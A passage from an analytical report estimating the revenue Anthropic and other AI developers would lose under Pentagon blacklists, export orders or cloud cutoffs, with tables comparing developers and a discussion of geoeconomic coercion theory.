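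The fraction lost depends on how much each customer earns from the Pentagon compared with what it saves by using Claude. A shipbuilder that makes $500 million a year from the navy and saves $5 million with Claude would drop Claude immediately. A software firm that makes $1 million from the Pentagon and saves $5 million with Claude would rather give up its Pentagon work. Krishna Rao's forecast that contractors would cut 50–100% of their spending covered companies that depend on the Pentagon, so it applies to firms like the shipbuilder. The high case uses the middle of his range, and the low case assumes that most customers behave like the software firm.

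Anthropic would lose 5% of its revenue, the low case, if only one or two big customers left. According to Sacra, Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of 5% each.

**Cloud hosts and chip suppliers.** Read literally, Hegseth's phrase "any commercial activity" would also have covered the companies that run Anthropic's computers, nearly all of which work for the Pentagon. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). It also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to the investor blog Inter Capital. These four companies and Nvidia have all agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

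In the low case, cloud providers keep renting computers to Anthropic but stop reselling Claude. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, up from 11% in 2023, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. The calculation assumes that half of those customers sign up with Anthropic directly. Anthropic would recover a little more by keeping the roughly 16 cents of each dollar that the platforms now take. In the high case, the providers stop hosting Anthropic after about five weeks, and it sells nothing for the rest of the year. It could hardly move elsewhere, since it already pays a premium for short-term computing, which suggests that there is little spare capacity.

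In the low case for an export order, the top models bring in 40% of Anthropic's sales, and half of the affected customers accept an older model. Anthropic keeps serving Americans, so only the third of its revenue that comes from abroad is at risk. That foreign share is for 2025, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). A stricter order would cost Anthropic more in consumer subscriptions than that share suggests. Nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States in September 2025, according to The Star's *Anthropic to triple international workforce as AI models drive growth outside US* (2025), though that figure includes people who pay nothing.

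In the high case, Anthropic takes its top models offline everywhere, as it did in June. Those models would have brought in 60% of sales, and only a quarter of that revenue moves to Anthropic's older models, because rivals would release better ones over the year.

### Which of these losses the company could survive

Losing every federal customer and all of the contractors' military work would cost Anthropic between $0.5 billion and $2.4 billion a year, or at most 3.5% of its revenue. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so strictly enforcing those rules could cost it more than losing every federal customer.

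The lost profit would be smaller still, because if Anthropic lost 2% of its sales, it could first give up some of the expensive short-term computing it has been renting.

A loss of 30% or 45% would be harder to absorb, because Anthropic can't cut its long contracts to match. Rijo reports that in November it disclosed commitments of about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure, up from the roughly $800 billion that observers had counted in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments outside that total. According to Dina's *We must pay Google the difference* (2026), an earlier draft of the prospectus listed $518 billion of computing that Anthropic largely could not cancel. By Sacra's account, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted sales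 still to come at the end of September, or about $1 for every $65 it had committed to spend.

Anthropic can draw on about $266 billion. At the end of September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion. In November it went public at $83 a share, above its initial price range, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The IPO and a private sale of shares to seven technology companies raised about $119.5 billion before expenses (EconoTimes (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*).

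Sacra puts Anthropic's commitments at $69.8 billion for the year from October 2026 and $447.5 billion in total before 2031, so about $116 billion a year is due after the first year. Judging by the third quarter, Anthropic's other cash costs are about $18 billion a year. If sales stayed at $68 billion a year, the company would fall short by $20 billion in the first year and $66 billion in each later year, and its money would last about 4.7 years.

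| Fall in revenue | How long $266 billion lasts |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7 years |
| 2% | 4.6 years |
| 30% | 3.6 years |
| 45% | 3.2 years |

This is not a forecast, since Anthropic signed these contracts expecting to grow quickly. But the first line shows that a company with these commitments would run out of money if it merely stopped growing, even without a blacklist. The most dangerous order is therefore one that stops growth. An export order on the newest models comes closest to doing that, since customers tend to spend more when a better model arrives. Investors would see the gap coming and refuse to refinance the company years before the cash ran out.

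The calculation doesn't apply to an order that barred hosting companies from supplying Anthropic with computers. Anthropic presumably wouldn't have to pay for those computers, but it would have no product to sell either.

The Pentagon's formal exclusion looks weak relative to Anthropic's value. Losing both Pentagon contracts and contractors' military work would cost the company at most $1.7 billion a year, so two years would cost at most $3.4 billion, or about 0.2% of its $1.5 trillion value. If dropping its two limits would have driven off enough staff and customers to reduce that value by even 0.5%, refusing was the better choice financially. Hegseth's broad version of the exclusion could have made refusing the worse choice, because it would have cost up to $20 billion a year. But a judge suspended it after 27 days, and a month of it would have cost between $0.3 billion and $1.7 billion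 on the same assumptions.

Companies have almost no way to challenge an export order in court. It is also the only one of the three costly scopes that a government can impose on a US developer by writing to that developer alone. Cutting off a developer's computing is the most destructive of the six threats but the least believable, because the US government would have to make Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia give up some of their largest customers' business, and three of those four bought Anthropic shares in November's private sale.

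### How other developers compare

The same formula works for other kinds of firm. Each row takes the harshest order that the government in question could plausibly issue.

| Developer and government | Order | Share exposed | Fraction lost | Yearly loss as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company that sells only AI, facing Washington | Export order on its top models | 13–60% | 50–75% | 7–45% |
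| Diversified US company such as Google, facing Washington | Export order on its top models | 5–15% | 20–50% | 1–8% |
| Chinese developer, facing Washington | Entity List | 10–50% | 25–60% | 3–30% |
| European developer, facing Washington | Ban on its products in the US | 25% | 40–100% | 10–25% |
| European developer, facing Washington | Entity List | 100% | 50–90% | 50–90% |
| Chinese developer, facing Beijing | Ban on sales at home | 40–100% | 50–100% | 20–100% |

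**Companies that sell only AI.** OpenAI would lose about the same share of its sales as Anthropic under the same order, but it is less able to absorb a bad year. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter to Anthropic's $17 billion and had an operating loss 24 times larger, though the two companies' accounts are hard to compare. Anthropic lost $567 million, which would put OpenAI's loss near $13.6 billion for the quarter, a rate of over $50 billion a year.

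OpenAI therefore depends on investors, as Zhipu did. Suppose it raises $50 billion at $1.25 trillion, the latest valuation it was seeking, by selling 3.8% of the company. If a blacklist cut the valuation by a fifth, it would have to sell 4.8% to raise the same amount. The extra dilution would cost existing owners roughly $9 billion, even if no customers left. A blacklist that made investors hesitate for a year could do far more damage, because the company needs the money to operate.

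**Diversified companies.** Google's federal business is surely bigger than Anthropic's, because it sells agencies cloud computing, office software and security services as well as models. Its parent, Alphabet, had revenue of a little over $400 billion in 2025. If federal sales make up 0.5–2% of that, a complete federal ban would cost $2 billion to $8 billion a year, which is several times what it would cost Anthropic but about the same share of revenue.

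The gap widens under the harsher orders. Google designs its own AI chips and owns its data centres, so officials cannot pressure an outside host. If the Commerce Department barred foreigners from its best model, Google could use an older one in its search engine and keep selling search advertisements. The table assumes that only 5–15% of Alphabet's revenue depends on having the newest model, and that it would lose less than half of that revenue in most cases. The loss of $4 billion to $30 billion is close to Anthropic's in dollars, but for Alphabet it would amount to a poor year.

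The formula leaves out the pressure officials can put on the rest of a developer's business, which is greater for Google than for Anthropic. The government sues Google over competition, reviews its takeovers and regulates much of what it does, so officials who want something from its AI business can threaten other parts of the company.

For Chinese developers facing Washington, the low case describes a firm like Zhipu, which sells mostly at home and kept growing after its listing. The high case assumes that half of a firm's sales depend on American chips or foreign customers and that it loses 60% of those sales, roughly the average fall in revenue that Albertson and colleagues found among listed Chinese firms.

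Washington can do little to stop Americans from using these companies' models. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, and Sacra reports that American firms such as Fireworks run its Kimi K3 on their own computers. The coding company Cursor built one of its own models on an earlier Kimi. The Entity List restricts what Americans supply to a listed firm, not what they take from it, so listing Moonshot would not stop American firms from running the copies they have. It would also cost Moonshot little, since the company earns nothing directly when others run a model it has given away.

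A second limit on the leverage is that Washington cannot threaten to list a firm it has already listed. It can only offer to remove the firm from the list, and that offer is hard to believe when a single department can block removal. Zhipu, like Huawei, also has no obvious concession to make in return.

Kaspersky, which made about a quarter of its sales in the United States, is the closest precedent for how a product ban would affect a European AI developer that sells there. A developer with the same exposure would lose about 10% of its revenue if American customers left at the rate Kaspersky's did after the ban on government use, and 25% if Washington closed the whole market to it. Either loss would be painful, but the company could survive it.

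The Entity List would be much worse, because it would put such a company in ZTE's position. The company could keep using the chips it owned, which is why the low case is 50%, but it would fall behind within a year or so. Its protection is political, since Washington would be attacking an ally's leading technology company, and governments in Paris or Berlin can retaliate in ways that Zhipu's customers can't. The chance p that the United States would carry out the threat is therefore probably small. A small chance of ruin can still persuade a young company to be accommodating, particularly if its next investors are American.

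A Chinese company that sells mainly to Chinese institutions could lose nearly all its revenue if Beijing told them to stop buying. Beijing would have less of this leverage over a company like MiniMax, which earns most of its revenue abroad. Beijing also controls access to capital at home, as Zhipu found when it tried to list in Shanghai. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start.

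Beijing has a reason to hold back, since it wants these companies to catch up with their American rivals. But a founder who lives in China has more than revenue to consider, and can't expect a court to suspend an order after 27 days. Leverage is greatest over developers whose market, funding and courts are all controlled by the government they are dealing with. American founders are better protected, but not entirely. Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal charges in his letter, and Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus.

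### What the theory of economic power predicts

The most developed theory of this kind of pressure is in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2023), by the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger. They argue that a government's power comes from its ability to threaten several separate relationships at once. A government that can make all of a firm's suppliers leave together has far more leverage than a single supplier, which the firm could replace.

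For Anthropic, a US developer, estimates put the Pentagon's own purchases at 0.5% of revenue at most. When the Pentagon pushes its contractors to join a blacklist, the possible loss rises to 30% of revenue, and it could reach 90% if the cloud companies joined too. The Pentagon's leverage comes mostly from other companies wanting its business.

In the same model, a target accepts a demand only if complying would hurt it less than losing the relationships. This is the inequality p × (m × T + F) > C with p set to 1. It explains why the government should match the size of its demand to the size of its threat, and why the Pentagon's exclusion could not win a concession on something Anthropic regarded as central to its purpose.

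In a later paper, *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger show that power rises much faster than the share of supply a government controls. A standard formula from trade economics gives a sense of this. If a government can cut off a share w of what a firm spends on some input, the cost of getting the same benefit from the remaining suppliers rises by a factor of

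(1 / (1 − w)) ^ (1 / (s − 1))

Here s measures how easily a firm can switch between suppliers. Take s as 3, an invented value that means moderately easy switching.

| Share of the input the government can cut off | Cost of replacing it, as a multiple of the old cost |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 3.2 |
| 99% | 10 |

A firm that moves a tenth of its supply out of the government's reach gains most of the available protection. Anthropic has spread its computing over Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which protects it if one of them fails or raises its prices, but not from Washington, which has authority over all four. Moving some of the work to a European data centre would help only a little, because the chips there would still come under American export rules. Chinese developers can now get at least some of their computing from Huawei, and on these figures even an inferior domestic supply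 takes away much of Washington's power over them.

The theory's assumption that a government can coordinate its threats fits the events of 2026 less well, because the Commerce Department and the Pentagon publicly contradicted each other over Anthropic. A developer that can settle with one department while fighting another faces less than the full power of the state. A future administration that put one negotiator in charge of the contracts, the export rules and the competition cases would have more leverage under the same laws.

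### Threats that work leave little trace

All of this evidence comes from blacklists that governments issued, which are an unrepresentative sample. A firm that expects to lose more by refusing than by complying will normally comply before a government blacklists it. The political scientist Daniel Drezner made this argument about sanctions between states in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). He found that American economic threats tended to succeed before the government imposed sanctions, so studies of imposed sanctions mostly examined the failures.

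Counting only the companies that a government formally blacklists can understate its leverage, as Trump's 2025 orders against law firms show. Of the five firms he named in orders, one settled (20%). Another eight made deals before he named them, so nine of 13 gave in (69%). Even 69% may be too low, because neither count includes firms that quietly turned down clients to avoid trouble.

AI developers have also given in without an order, as OpenAI did when it restricted the release of GPT-5.6, though it's rarely clear why. David Linthicum, the cloud analyst, told Roytburg that the June order could have a "chilling effect" on research and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. If a company delays a release for that reason, there will be no public record of it. Anthropic's refusal in February is therefore weak evidence of what the typical developer would do. Anthropic had fast-growing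 private sales, rich investors and founders who had made their limits on military use part of the company's identity, which made C high or the threat small.

Cases in which firms openly defied a government can also make blacklists look more damaging than they usually are. When a firm refuses publicly, the government has a reason to punish it harshly to deter others. Anthropic faced several measures at once, whereas a developer that quietly declined a contract would probably have lost only the contract. The largest loss estimates in the public record also come from firms that were suing.

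Another gap in the record can make governments' threats look more effective than they are. When an official hints at a listing, the firm refuses and the official drops the matter, the firm has no reason to publicise it and the official has good reason not to. Nobody knows how many such bluffs there have been. If there have been many, threats work less often than the public deals suggest, and the law firms' 69% would be too high after all.

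These biases affect the estimated loss from a given order less than the estimated chance that a developer gives in. For example, the size of Anthropic's Pentagon contract doesn't depend on who chose to fight. The weakest estimate is the fraction of their spending that military contractors would have withdrawn under Hegseth's broad ban, because the injunction came before most of them had to choose.
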